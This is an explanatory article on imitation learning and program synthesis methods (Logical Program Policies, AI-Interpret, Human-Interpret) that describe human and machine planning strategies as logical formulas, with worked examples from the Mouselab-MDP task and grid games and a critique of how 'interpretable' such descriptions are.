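# Describing imitated behaviour as logical formulas and programs

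## What it means to describe behaviour by a formula

Describing behaviour by a formula is a way to make a decision rule readable. A researcher records what an agent, such as a person, a game-playing program or a trained neural network, does in many situations. An algorithm then searches for a short logical expression or program that would make the same choices. The methods come from imitation learning, which looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that reproduces recorded choices, and program synthesis, which automatically searches for a program that meets a specification or fits examples. Psychologists have used these methods to describe how people plan, and machine-learning researchers have used them to describe what a trained system does.

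A small example comes from Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*. An agent faces a tree-shaped diagram in which every node hides a number. It opens only the outermost nodes, the leaves, and it stops as soon as one of them shows the highest value the tree can hold. One line of logic captures this:

`not(is_observed) AND is_leaf AND not(is_max_observed)`

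The formula is true of a possible next node if that node is an unopened leaf and the agent has not yet found the highest value.

### From a formula to a policy

The *state* in this example is what the agent knows, namely which nodes it has opened and which numbers it found there. An *action* is opening a specific node or stopping. A *policy* gives, for each state, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action. A *demonstration* is a recorded pair of a state and the agent's action in it, or a sequence of such pairs. For example, a demonstration might record that two leaves are open, showing −24 and 24, and that the agent then opens the leaf on the far right.

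The three tests in the formula are *predicates*, yes-or-no tests on a state and an action. A predicate can depend only on the node (whether it is a leaf), only on the state (whether the maximum has appeared), or on both (whether the agent has already opened this node). A *domain-specific language* (DSL) consists of the predicates and construction rules from which a description may be built. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) defines 41 base predicates for trees of this kind and a grammar for combining them, which together generate 14,206 predicates. One compound predicate tests whether a node is the deepest among those still unopened.

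Many of these methods write their formulas in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), an OR of ANDs, where each AND combines predicates or their negations. The example above is a single AND. Describing an agent that first opens the three nodes next to the start, and then opens anything, takes two ANDs joined by an OR. The first is true of an unopened node next to the start while any of those three is still closed. The second is true of any unopened node once all three are open. DNF is convenient because it converts directly into a decision tree and back, with each AND corresponding to one path that ends in "yes".

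A formula on its own is not yet a policy, since it gives only a yes or a no for each action. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, supplied the rule that several later methods took over. Write h(s, a) = 1 if the formula is true of action a in state s (the formula "accepts" the action) and h(s, a) = 0 if it is false. The policy then chooses evenly among the accepted actions:

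π(a | s) = h(s, a) / Σ h(s, a′), with the sum running over all actions a′.

If the tree has six leaves and all are closed, the example formula gives each leaf a probability of one in six and every inner node a probability of zero. Once the agent has opened two leaves without finding the maximum, the other four get one quarter each. Silver and colleagues justify the even split by noting that a demonstrator may pick at random among several optimal actions. But the even split also means that a person who always opens leaves from left to right gets the same formula as one who opens them in no fixed order, unless the DSL contains a predicate that distinguishes left from right.

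When the formula accepts no action, Silver and colleagues have the policy choose uniformly at random among all actions. In the flowcharts that Skirzyński and colleagues derived from their formulas, a "no" for every node means that the person should stop looking. A reader therefore needs to know the convention to tell whether the one-line formula above describes an agent that stops once it has found the maximum or one that then starts opening nodes at random.

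### The Mouselab-MDP task

The tree comes from a planning task that Callaway, Lieder and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mouselab-MDP*. People plan in their heads, so a record of only their final decision misses most of the planning. Many ways of planning lead to the same decision, and people's own reports can be incomplete or wrong, as Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) point out in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*. An older design, Mouselab, addressed this problem for one-off choices. In a choice between apartments, for example, it hid each apartment's rent, size and location and recorded which of these people clicked to see. Mouselab-MDP extends the idea to chains of decisions. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that picks an action in some state, receives a reward, and moves to a new state that depends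 only on the old state and the action.

In the common version, the participant guides a spider (in some studies a monkey) along a path of three steps. The start connects to three nodes, each of those leads to one further node, and each of these forks into two. This "3-1-2" tree has 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 nodes and six paths. Every node hides a gain or a loss. Before moving, the participant may click on as many nodes as they like, at a fee of 1 per click. A click reveals the node's value, but the participant collects it only if the spider later passes through that node. The score is the sum of the three rewards on the chosen path minus the fees. The computer records every click, the value it revealed, and the path the participant took.

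Skirzyński and colleagues used three versions of the task, which differ in where the large numbers appear. Within each set, every value is equally likely.

| Nodes | Variance increases with depth | Variance decreases with depth | Constant variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 nearest the start | −4, −2, 2, 4 | −48, −24, 24, 48 | −10, −5, 5, 10 |
| 3 in the middle | −8, −4, 4, 8 | −8, −4, 4, 8 | −10, −5, 5, 10 |
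| 6 outermost | −48, −24, 24, 48 | −4, −2, 2, 4 | −10, −5, 5, 10 |

The increasing version is the one where the leaves-first strategy makes sense. A path that ends in 48 is worth at least 48 − 8 − 4 = 36, and a path that ends in 24 is worth at most 24 + 8 + 4 = 36. Once a 48 turns up, no path with a lower ending can beat it, so there is little to gain from further clicks. The chance that none of the six leaves holds a 48 is (3/4)⁶, or about 18%. In that case, the formula runs out of unopened leaves after six clicks, and the agent stops there too.

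The formula describes where the agent looks. The agent chooses its route by a separate and much simpler rule, which is to take the best path found. The picture is small, but its state space is large, because twelve nodes with four possible values each can be filled in 4¹², or more than 16 million, ways. Nobody could read a policy written out as a table of that size, which is a large part of the appeal of a one-line formula.

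### Six steps, and what each can lose

The methods use different algorithms but mostly follow the same sequence: record behaviour, fit a model to it, search for a formula, shorten the formula, put it into words, and test the result. Some skip steps. Silver and colleagues search for formulas directly in the demonstrations, without fitting a model first. AI-Interpret, the algorithm in Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder's paper, records no human behaviour because it starts from a policy that a computer has calculated to be optimal. Human-Interpret, the algorithm of Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, includes every step, so it best shows where information is lost.

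The way behaviour is recorded limits any later description of it. Jain and colleagues explicitly assume that each click in Mouselab-MDP represents one act of mental simulation. They also acknowledge that clicks measure thinking only indirectly, and that having to click may change how people normally decide.

To fit a model, Human-Interpret sorts the recorded click sequences into groups by expectation-maximisation, a standard clustering procedure. It represents each group by a softmax policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of features and turns the scores into probabilities. The algorithm then simplifies this policy by keeping only the top-scoring actions in each state and making them equally likely, and it draws new demonstrations from the result. The final description is therefore of the model and only indirectly of the people, and the two can differ widely. For one group, the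 algorithm produced the description "Do not click", which agreed perfectly with the fitted model, but the group's actual choices reached only 26% of the likelihood they would have had if everyone had followed the description. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to the clustering, which had probably grouped together behaviour too varied for one softmax policy to capture.

AI-Interpret and Human-Interpret use a Bayesian search that weighs a formula's simplicity against its fit, and the search can find only formulas that the DSL can express. An earlier manual analysis of the same data had identified a strategy of stopping after two leaves in a row show the second-highest reward, which people used in around 6% of trials. Human-Interpret missed it because none of the 14,000-odd predicates refers to the second-highest reward. The search may also drop demonstrations of the model's behaviour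 that it fails to describe, and in this study it used only 67% of them. The method can therefore produce a formula even when the DSL lacks some of the predicates it needs, but that formula may be simple because the search dropped the cases that didn't fit.

*Pruning* shortens a formula by removing predicates. Removing a predicate from an AND can only enlarge the set of actions the AND accepts. Without `is_leaf`, for example, the example agent may open any node until it finds the maximum. Human-Interpret removes a predicate when doing so makes people's recorded clicks more probable. This protects the average fit, but it could still remove a condition that matters only in rare states.

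Putting the result into words takes more than replacing symbols with phrases. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, noticed that a flowchart made from a DNF formula only checks a step the person is already considering. To use it, the person has to think of a node, run it through the questions, and start again with another node if the answer is no. Their remedy was a *procedural formula*, made of steps joined by words borrowed from linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences. NEXT means that what follows applies from the following moment on. UNTIL means that the agent keeps to a step until some condition becomes true. UNLESS names an exception, a condition under which the agent skips a step or does not go back to repeat an earlier one. In this form the example becomes:

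`not(is_observed) AND is_leaf UNTIL is_max_observed`

The test for the maximum is now a condition for stopping instead of one of the checks on each node, which also makes clear what happens when no node passes. A *predicate dictionary*, a fixed table with an English phrase for each predicate and rules for joining the phrases, then gives an instruction to click on unobserved leaves and repeat this until the last one uncovers a 48. Someone writes the table by hand, and their choice of phrases becomes part of the description.

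### Three questions behind the word "interpretable"

The last step is to test the description. In a paper, "interpretable" may mean that the description matches the behaviour, that a person can read and apply it, or that it gives the agent's reasons for acting. These claims need separate tests, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The *fidelity* of a description is how often it agrees with the behaviour or model it is meant to describe. AI-Interpret uses a looser standard for its formulas, the reward they earn. In the increasing-variance task, its flowchart earns 39.17 points per round, against 39.97 for the optimal policy it imitates. This is a strong result for a decision aid, but the two policies could earn nearly the same reward while clicking on different nodes. The looser standard becomes a real problem with human data. AI-Interpret requires a formula to earn at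 least a set share of the original policy's reward, so a formula that earned fifty times as much as a bad planner would pass while describing that planner badly. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore had Human-Interpret limit the difference in reward instead, which is a better test but still measures reward rather than agreement.

Only experiments with people can show whether a person can read and apply a description. The flowchart studies measured click agreement, the share of a participant's clicks that the flowchart allows, with missing clicks counted as errors. A description can be faithful without being readable, and vice versa. A table with an entry for each of the millions of states would match the optimal policy perfectly but be too long for people to use. The description "Do not click" is very easy to follow, but it was a poor fit for the people it described.

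Reasons are the hardest of the three to recover because, as Jain and colleagues note, many different cognitive mechanisms could have generated any observed behaviour. Suppose one agent stops at 48 because it knows that 48 is the maximum and has worked out that looking further is not worth the fee, while another has learned a habit of stopping when it sees the number 48. In the increasing-variance task, the two can make identical clicks and get the same formula, which fits both perfectly and is easy to read. If the outer nodes could hold 96, the first agent would have a reason to keep looking, but the second would still stop. The Human-Interpret vocabulary contains both readings, since its DSL defines the relevant predicate as uncovering the maximum possible value and its dictionary prints this as uncovering "a 48". The recorded clicks don't favour either explanation, so a better search over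 them would not help. Distinguishing the two would require changing the task or looking inside the agent.

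## Learning game tactics as logical formulas from a few demonstrations

Games make a good first test because a researcher who knows the winning tactic can compare it with the formula an algorithm finds. Logical Program Policies (LPP), the method for which Silver and colleagues devised the even-split rule, learns such tactics from about ten recorded games or fewer. Skirzyński and colleagues later used LPP to find the formulas in AI-Interpret and Human-Interpret, so its weaknesses are likely to show up in the planning studies too.

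The simplest game is a version of Nim. Two columns of grey cells stand for two piles of tokens, and the other cells in the grid are white. Clicking a grey cell turns that cell and all the grey cells above it white, which removes those tokens. The players take turns, and whoever removes the last token wins. The winning tactic is *levelling*, which means cutting the taller pile down to the height of the shorter one. The opponent then has to make the piles unequal, and the player levels them again. Eventually the opponent empties one pile and the player takes the rest of the tokens.

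All levelling clicks share the same local pattern: the clicked cell is grey, the cell beside it in the other column is white, and the cell below that white one is grey. With piles of seven and three, the clicked cell is the fourth from the bottom of the taller pile, but the rule "click the fourth cell" would fail for most other heights.

### Predicates built from five parts

Logical program policies (LPP) have two levels: small programs generated from a domain-specific language (DSL) serve as predicates, and a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) combines them. An algorithm can combine hand-written predicates quickly, but a programmer has to write new ones for each game. Searching for a whole policy written as a program leaves the programmer less to do, but there are far too many possible programs.

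The DSL has five parts. Every predicate starts by pointing at a cell, which is either the clicked cell (`at_action_cell`) or a cell that holds a given value (`at_cell_with_value`). It can check the value of that cell (`cell_is_value`) or move the pointer by a fixed offset before checking (`shifted`). `scanning` moves the pointer repeatedly in one direction until one of two conditions holds, and returns true if the first condition holds before the second. A single scan can check whether a queen's diagonal is clear on a chessboard of any size, which no test on a fixed number of squares can do.

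These five parts contain a good deal of human knowledge about grid games. In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logic over Programs*, a longer account of the same work, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that card games or arithmetic problems would need a different DSL. Language models have since taken over some of the work of encoding such knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes both the tests for a grid world, such as whether a key is in the cell ahead, and the policy that uses them.

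### Simplicity against fit

LPP ranks formulas by their posterior, the prior probability multiplied by the likelihood. The prior comes from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for generating predicates at random in which every rule has a fixed probability. Generating the predicate "the clicked cell has value v" takes four choices:

- starting at the clicked cell (0.5)
- staying there instead of shifting (0.5)
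- checking a value instead of scanning (0.5)
- picking v from the |V| values that cells can have in this game (1/|V|)

The predicate's probability is the product 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/|V|, which is 1/24 in a game with three cell values. The same test on the cell to the right also needs a horizontal offset (0.25), a positive direction (0.5) and a distance of one (0.99), so its probability is about 1/194. A distance of two has a probability of 0.0099, which makes a test on a cell two steps away a hundred times less probable than a test on the adjacent cell. Scans avoid this penalty because they don't specify a distance. With three cell values, a scan along the row for one value before another is about twice as probable as a test on the cell two steps to the right. This suits games that come in many sizes, where the exact distance to something rarely matters.

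The prior of a formula is proportional to the product of the probabilities of its predicates. Logical connectives don't affect the prior, so "is white" and "is not white" have the same prior, as do two formulas that group the same predicates differently.

The likelihood measures how well a formula fits the demonstrations. It is proportional to the product of π(a | s) over all the recorded moves, with π given by the even-split rule. Suppose one formula accepts any grey cell with a white cell beside it. With piles of seven and three, it accepts the fourth to the seventh cells of the taller pile, so it gives the demonstrated click a probability of 1/4. The levelling formula accepts only the demonstrated click and gives it a probability of 1. Over ten such moves, the looser formula's likelihood is 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million, even though it accepts every move the expert made.

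To be more precise, the levelling formula needs one more predicate for each column, a test on the diagonal cell, whose prior is about 1/196 with three cell values. Considering only the taller pile's column, the evidence justifies the extra test after four such moves, because 4⁴ = 256 is more than 196, but not after three, because 4³ is only 64. LPP can learn from so few games because each recorded move is evidence against looser formulas that would also have allowed other moves, so a handful of moves can justify a more specific rule.

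A single mistake by the expert can eliminate the correct formula, because a formula's likelihood drops to zero if it accepts some action in a state but not the recorded one. Silver and colleagues therefore assumed that the expert makes a random move with probability ε, so each factor in the likelihood becomes (1 − ε)π(a | s) + ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of possible actions. To test this in Nim, they replaced moves at random with a probability of 20%. With ε at zero, the search found no formula that fitted the noisy games, and performance collapsed. With a large ε, it found very simple formulas and treated every move that didn't fit as noise. A tiny, non-zero ε worked consistently, even though the real error rate was 20%. A formula may therefore be short because the researcher chose a large ε, just as one from AI-Interpret may be short because the method dropped some demonstrations.

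### From recorded moves to a formula

The algorithm still needs a way to find formulas with good scores. LPP's main idea is to turn this search into a classification problem, which standard software solves quickly.

The recorded moves are the positive examples. For every recorded state, LPP also creates *anti-demonstrations*, which pair the state with each action the expert did not take. In a Nim grid with two columns and eight rows, one recorded click yields one positive example and 15 negative ones. Some negative labels may be wrong, because the expert may have had other equally good moves, but Silver and colleagues expect such errors to be a small fraction of the negatives. The tree learner also only proposes formulas. LPP selects which ones to keep using the posterior, which penalises a formula for accepting extra actions but does not rule it out.

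LPP then generates predicates one at a time, from the most probable under the grammar to the least. It evaluates each on all the examples and records the answers. For four possible clicks in the taller, left-hand pile, with piles of seven and three, part of the resulting table looks like this:

| Row of the click, from the bottom | Clicked cell white? | Right neighbour white? | Lower-right cell white? | Expert clicked it? |
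| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | no | no |

A decision-tree learner finds the predicate in this table that best separates the expert's clicks from the rest. It splits the examples by whether that predicate is true and repeats the process within each part. LPP then turns the finished tree into a formula, with one AND clause for each path that ends in "yes".

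Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Imitation Learning with Disjunctions of Conjunctions of Programs*, an earlier workshop version with a slightly different DSL, print the formula that the method learned for Nim. In shorthand, it is:

`(not white(here) AND white(right) AND not white(lower right))`
`OR`
`(not white(here) AND not white(right) AND white(left) AND not white(lower left))`

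This is the levelling tactic, with one AND for each column. The last test in each line is "not white" rather than "grey", which matters at the end of the game, when the other pile is empty and the correct click is on the lowest cell. The diagonal cell is then outside the grid and is neither grey nor white, so "not white" holds but "grey" would fail.

One of the seven tests, `not white(right)`, is redundant. In a grid with two columns, a cell with a white left neighbour must be in the right-hand column, so it has no right neighbour. The test probably comes from the tree. If the tree splits on the right neighbour before the left one, every path to a click in the right-hand column follows the "no" branch of that split, and the conversion copies this condition into the formula.

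At each iteration, LPP runs the tree learner five times with different random seeds and scores the resulting formulas. It keeps the best 25 found so far and weights them in proportion to their posteriors. The search can stop once new predicates are so improbable that no formula containing one could enter the top 25. To choose a move, the agent takes a weighted vote:

π*(s) = argmax over a of Σ q(μ) μ(a | s)

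Here μ runs over the policies defined by the 25 formulas, and q(μ) is each one's weight.

Plain search through complete formulas is much harder. The shortest winning formula for Nim uses six predicates, and the published paper counts 108 predicates at one level of the grammar and "more than 13,506,156,000" policies with six or fewer. That number is exactly the number of ordered lists of one to five different predicates chosen from 108. Lists of six add almost 1.4 trillion, though many of these differ only in order, and neither figure includes negations or different groupings into ANDs and ORs. The published figure therefore isn't an exact count, but plain search is still much harder. Adding a hundredth predicate vastly increases the number of possible formulas but adds only one column to the tree learner's table. LPP found a winning policy for Nim with fewer than 100 predicates in about a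 second on a laptop, while six hours of plain search found none.

The tree learner is fast because it greedily picks each predicate for its immediate usefulness. It can therefore miss pairs of predicates that help only in combination, and it doesn't try to find the shortest formula. Other methods, such as the one Demirović, Schilling and Lukina present in *In Search of Trees*, construct decision-tree policies by search.

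### Results in six games

Silver and colleagues tested LPP on six games with the same DSL. Each game had 20 instances, 11 for training and 9 for testing, and the grids varied in size. A game counted as lost if the agent had not won within 60 steps. The table also gives the size of the highest-scoring formula for each game, after training on all 11 demonstrations with 10,000 predicates. The last column counts every use of one of the DSL's five parts.

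| Game | Winning tactic | Predicates | Primitive calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nim | Level the two piles | 11 | 32 |
| Checkmate Tactic | Move the queen between the two kings | 23 | 60 |
| Chase | Trap a fleeing rabbit with a wall, then catch it | 97 | 244 |
| Stop the Fall | Stack blocks under a parachutist to keep him away from fire, then turn on gravity | 17 | 50 |
| Reach for the Star | Build stairs and walk a robot up them | 34 | 151 |
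| Fence In | Enclose a sheep with fences in Minecraft | 9 | 40 |

For each number of demonstrations from one to ten, the researchers trained on ten different sets and reported the average and best results. In every game, at least one set of five or fewer demonstrations led to a policy that won all nine test games. This best case is roughly what a teacher could achieve by choosing good examples.

A standard convolutional network won all its training games but generalised badly to the test games. A fully convolutional network, which applies the same local computation everywhere on the grid, did better on the test games but remained far behind LPP. Silver and colleagues tried more data in two games, and both networks eventually caught up. The fully convolutional network needed 100 demonstrations for Nim and 500 for Checkmate Tactic, while the standard network needed 1,000 and 5,000. Plain program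 search reached about 45% in Nim and zero in the other games.

These comparisons don't show that formulas are inherently better learners than networks. The researchers designed the DSL with these games in mind, and the networks had to learn from data much of what the DSL already contained. Silver and colleagues make a similar point themselves, since they present LPP as an argument for putting prior knowledge into a learner. A fairer test is to give a network the same predicates, which they did in a set of ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. The longer account gives the share of test games won in five of the games:

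| Version | Nim | Checkmate Tactic | Chase | Stop the Fall | Reach for the Star |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neural network on the same 10,000 predicates | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.22 |
| Same network with a penalty on large weights | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LPP with a uniform prior | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LPP with a prior that only counts predicates | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 |

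A network given all the predicates won no games of Chase or Stop the Fall, so the predicates alone do not explain the result. The evidence for the grammar prior is weaker. Replacing it with a simple count of predicates reduced wins from nine out of nine test games to seven (a score of 0.78) in both Checkmate Tactic and Stop the Fall. But removing the preference for simplicity altogether reduced wins in Checkmate Tactic from nine to four. Simplicity seems to help the policy carry over to new games as well as making it easier to read.

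### How much of the policy a person can read

Even with this preference, some formulas are long. The formula for Chase has 97 predicates and 244 primitive calls. Silver and colleagues consider programs of about 250 primitives a success because they put the limit of competing neural methods at around ten. That length is impressive as a search result, but a reader won't recover the tactic, "trap the rabbit, then catch it", from 97 tests. The formula for Nim has 11 predicates where six would do, and Silver and colleagues suggest pruning as a remedy.

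Silver and colleagues offer one AND from the formula for Stop the Fall, which picks the first block to place, as evidence that the policies are interpretable. It accepts a cell if the cell is empty, a fixed block lies directly below, the cell above does not contain a block that the player has drawn, the cell is not the green button, and a scan upwards reaches the parachutist before any block. The test for the green button is redundant, because an empty cell can't be a button. None of the tests concerns fire, so Silver and colleagues could predict just by reading the rule that the agent might place an unnecessary block in a game without fire, a situation missing from the demonstrations.

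However, the prediction is about the highest-scoring formula, while the agent acts on the weighted vote of all 25. Suppose the top formula has a weight of 0.5 and accepts actions A and B, while two others, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, accept only C. The top formula's weight is split between A and B, which get 0.25 each, and C gets 0.5. The agent therefore chooses C, which the top formula rejects, and someone who had read only that formula would think the agent had malfunctioned.

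How much this matters depends on how often the vote differs from the top formula. Silver and colleagues describe the gain from using the full mixture as "modest", which suggests that the top formula usually wins the same games. But two policies can win the same games with different moves, except in Nim, where levelling is the only way to beat a perfect opponent. The share of states in which the agent's chosen move satisfies the top formula would measure fidelity more directly. One could also have the agent use only the top formula, which would perform slightly worse but let readers see the whole policy.

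### When several formulas fit the same moves

The mixture exists because several formulas usually fit the demonstrations. In one test game of Stop the Fall, reported in the workshop paper, the agent won but placed one more block than it needed to. Silver and colleagues infer that the learned policy kept the parachutist away from every kind of object, and that there were too few demonstrations to rule out a danger from ordinary grey blocks. "Avoid fire" and "avoid everything" both fitted what the expert had done, and they differ only in games that the expert had not played.

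The prior may not break such a tie. The grammar gives every cell value the same probability, so replacing "fire" with "grey block" in a predicate leaves the prior unchanged. If the two formulas also fit the demonstrations equally well, their posteriors are identical, and the researcher's choice of which one to print is arbitrary. A person would guess that fire is the danger because they know what fire is, but in the DSL fire is just another cell value.

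The right way to break this kind of tie is to add a demonstration in which the two formulas recommend different moves. Until then, their disagreement can guide exploration. After one demonstration of Stop the Fall, the mixture gave significant weight to six different actions at the start of a new game. Silver and colleagues used these weights to guide exploration in Q-learning, a method that learns from trial and error, and it found a good policy faster than with random exploration. Agreement among the 25 formulas is less informative, because many of them may be rewordings of one rule, and the greedy tree learner may have missed a conflicting formula that fits just as well.

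A learned policy can also match the expert's score in short games but do worse in longer ones. In a preliminary experiment, LPP learned to play the Atari game Breakout from 500 frames of one expert game, after the researchers specified which colours mattered. In each of ten new 500-frame games, the learned policy broke three bricks, as many as the expert. When the games continued, it broke 8.8 bricks on average before losing the ball, with a standard deviation of 7.5, while the expert could keep the ball in play for several thousand frames.

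Statisticians call this multiplicity the "Rashomon effect". According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), Leo Breiman introduced the term into modelling in 2001, after Kurosawa's film, to describe many good models having similar error rates. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, study a stricter case, in which the policies also behave identically. They trained neural networks on the same optimal moves from different random starting weights, and used a model checker to trace all the states each network could reach. Some networks took the same action in every one of those states but differed in which inputs influenced them most. When the environment changed, combining such networks could work better than using just one, so they must no longer have all acted alike.

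Formulas have the same problem, as the superfluous test in Nim shows. With two piles, the formula picks the same clicks with or without `not white(right)`. Now suppose there are three piles, with three, seven and two tokens, and consider the fourth cell of the middle pile. The shorter formula accepts it, because the cell to its left is white and the one below that is grey. The longer formula rejects it, because the cell to its right is also white. Any claim that the two formulas are equivalent must therefore be limited to games with two piles.

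## Turning an optimal planner into a flowchart people can follow

LPP searches for a formula that accounts for all of the demonstrator's moves. AI-Interpret, which Skirzyński and colleagues built on LPP, accepts a formula that accounts for many of the moves and still scores well. They wanted to give people a flowchart to help them plan, but the computer-calculated policy they started from was too complex to turn directly into one.

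### Calculating the best way to look for information

The policy determines which node to open next in the Mouselab-MDP task and when to stop. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues define the best planning strategy as the one that maximises the expected value of the resulting plan minus the cost of planning. In this task, that difference is the average score.

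Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, show how to calculate it. They treat planning itself as a Markov decision process. The state is a *belief state* b, which lists the values the agent has seen and the values each closed node might still hold. Opening a node costs 1. Stopping pays the expected total of the path that looks best at that point. The long-run value of each option is then:

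Q(b, stop) = the largest expected total of any path, given b

Q(b, open node k) = −1 + the average of V(b′) over the values that node k might show

Here b′ is the belief state after the click, and V(b′) is the value of the best option in b′. The calculation works backwards from the states in which all twelve nodes are open. In those states the agent can only stop, so V is easy to work out. These values are then used to calculate V for states with eleven open nodes, then ten, and so on. Each node is either closed or shows one of four values, so there are 5¹², or about 244 million, belief states, although many are mirror images.

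Suppose the agent has opened five of the six leaves in the increasing-variance task, and the best value so far is 24. The closed inner nodes are worth zero on average, so stopping now earns 24 points on average. The last leaf has a one in four chance of holding a 48, which would improve the plan by 24 points. Opening it therefore adds 6 points on average, more than the fee of 1, so the policy opens it.

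This makes the planner an unusually good test case. Nobody knows exactly why a person clicks where they do, but this policy makes each click because no other option has a higher Q. People still lack a short description of the policy's clicks.

### Stating the problem

Let D be the demonstrations of the policy π, and let J(π) be the reward π earns on average. Let F be the set of DNF formulas in which no AND has more than d predicates, and let π_f be the policy that follows formula f. AI-Interpret tries to solve this problem:

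choose f in F to imitate as many demonstrations in D as possible

subject to J(π_f) ≥ α · J(π)

The number α is the share of the original reward that the formula has to achieve. This condition is needed because a formula that accepted every action would be compatible with every demonstration but uninformative. The limit d keeps each AND short, but the formula can still be long because d doesn't limit how many ANDs it joins with ORs.

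The formula must reach a fixed share of the reward, but it does not have to imitate any minimum share of the demonstrations.

### How AI-Interpret chooses what to describe

There are far too many subsets of the demonstrations to try each one, so AI-Interpret sorts the demonstrations into groups and drops whole groups at a time.

The method first evaluates every predicate in the DSL on every recorded pair of a state and an action. The results for each pair form a long list of zeros and ones, called its *truth-value vector*. Opening a first leaf and opening a second leaf after seeing −24 have similar vectors, because most predicates have the same value for both. Opening an inner node has a rather different vector. Hierarchical clustering, a standard method that builds groups out of smaller groups of similar items, then divides the pairs into clusters.

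AI-Interpret next runs LPP on each cluster separately and gives the cluster a score:

score = posterior of the best formula for the cluster × the cluster's share of all the data

A cluster scores well if it is large and a simple formula fits it, so rare behaviour scores badly. So does behaviour that needs many predicates, because the prior penalises its formula. Simplicity depends on the DSL, so if the DSL had a single predicate for some complicated pattern, clicks that follow that pattern would get a better score.

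The main loop then works as follows:

1. Run LPP on all the remaining data, first allowing only one predicate per AND, then two, and so on up to d.
2. Simulate the policy that each formula defines and estimate its reward.
3. If at least one formula earns the required share α, stop. Among the formulas whose rewards are within a small tolerance of the best, return the one with the fewest predicates.
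4. If none does, delete the cluster with the lowest score and start again.

The algorithm deletes data only when it fails to find a good enough formula, and it deletes the rarest or most awkward behaviour first. It never goes back to check whether a different deletion would have been enough, so it may not find the formula that imitates the most demonstrations.

To produce the flowcharts, Skirzyński and colleagues used 64 demonstrations, each a complete round from the first click to the decision to stop. They used the DSL of 14,206 predicates and set α to 0.7, d to 5 and the tolerance to 0.025. In the increasing-variance task, this produced the leaves-first rule.

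| Task | What the rule tells people to do | Share of the optimal reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increasing variance | Open leaves until a 48 appears | 98% |
| Decreasing variance | Look at the nodes next to the start | 94% |
| Constant variance | Follow a two-stage rule that refers to the best path so far and changes once a 10 appears | 75% |

The constant-variance task is hard to summarise because no level of the tree matters more than another, and what to open next depends on what the agent has already found. Following the best description AI-Interpret returned loses a quarter of the reward.

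### Four experiments with people

The researchers used a predicate dictionary to turn each formula into questions for a flowchart, then tested the flowcharts on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They measured click agreement and the *expected score*, the average score a participant's clicks would earn, which removes the effect of luck.

Experiments 1, 2 and 3 compared people who had a flowchart with people who had none, in the increasing-, decreasing- and constant-variance tasks respectively. In all three, the flowchart brought people's clicks closer to the rule. Their scores improved significantly in the increasing- and constant-variance tasks but not in the decreasing-variance task, where people had little to learn from the flowchart because they already tend to look at the nearest rewards first. When Callaway and colleagues gave people this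 task without any aid, 99.7% of first clicks were on a node next to the start.

Experiment 3 is the most demanding test because it uses the constant-variance rule, which is the hardest to follow. The flowchart was interactive, and participants were free to ignore its output. Skirzyński and colleagues recruited 149 people and excluded 30 who needed four or more attempts at a quiz. In Experiment 4, they compared flowcharts with feedback in all three tasks, recruiting 481 people and excluding 41 who never clicked in the test rounds.

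| Measure | Exp. 3, no flowchart (60 people) | Exp. 3, flowchart (59) | Exp. 4, feedback (226) | Exp. 4, flowchart (214) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median click agreement | 33.5% | 54.0% | 34.9% | 49.8% |
| People above 50% agreement | 10% | 57.6% | 23.9% | 49.5% |
| People above 80% agreement | 0% | 25.4% | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| Median expected score per round | 4.00 | 6.20 | 14.25 | 20.10 |

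In Experiment 3, people with the flowchart tended to have higher agreement (U = 651, p < .001) and higher scores (U = 1097.5, p < .001) than people without it, based on Mann–Whitney tests, which compare the rankings of two groups. The U values imply that a randomly chosen person with the flowchart would have higher agreement than a randomly chosen person without it about 82% of the time, and a higher score about 69% of the time. People who followed the rule more closely also tended to score higher (r = .546).

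These effects are large, but they don't show that most people could follow the flowchart, since three quarters of those who had it reached at most 80% agreement. The two groups were also paid differently. The control group earned a bonus for its score, while the flowchart group gained or lost 10 cents per click depending on whether the flowchart allowed it. Some of the difference in agreement may therefore come from paying one group to agree. The difference in scores is more convincing, because the flowchart group scored higher without being paid for its score.

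Skirzyński and colleagues write that people in the control group saw a reminder if they tried to move after opening fewer than three nodes. But the reminder refers to nodes "that the flowchart allows clicking", which would make sense only for the flowchart group, so it is unclear who saw it. If the flowchart group did, the reminder itself may have produced some of the extra clicks. This matters because people tend to plan too little in this task. Callaway and colleagues found that stopping too early accounted for 28.3% of people's departures from the optimal policy, and stopping too late for only 6.3%.

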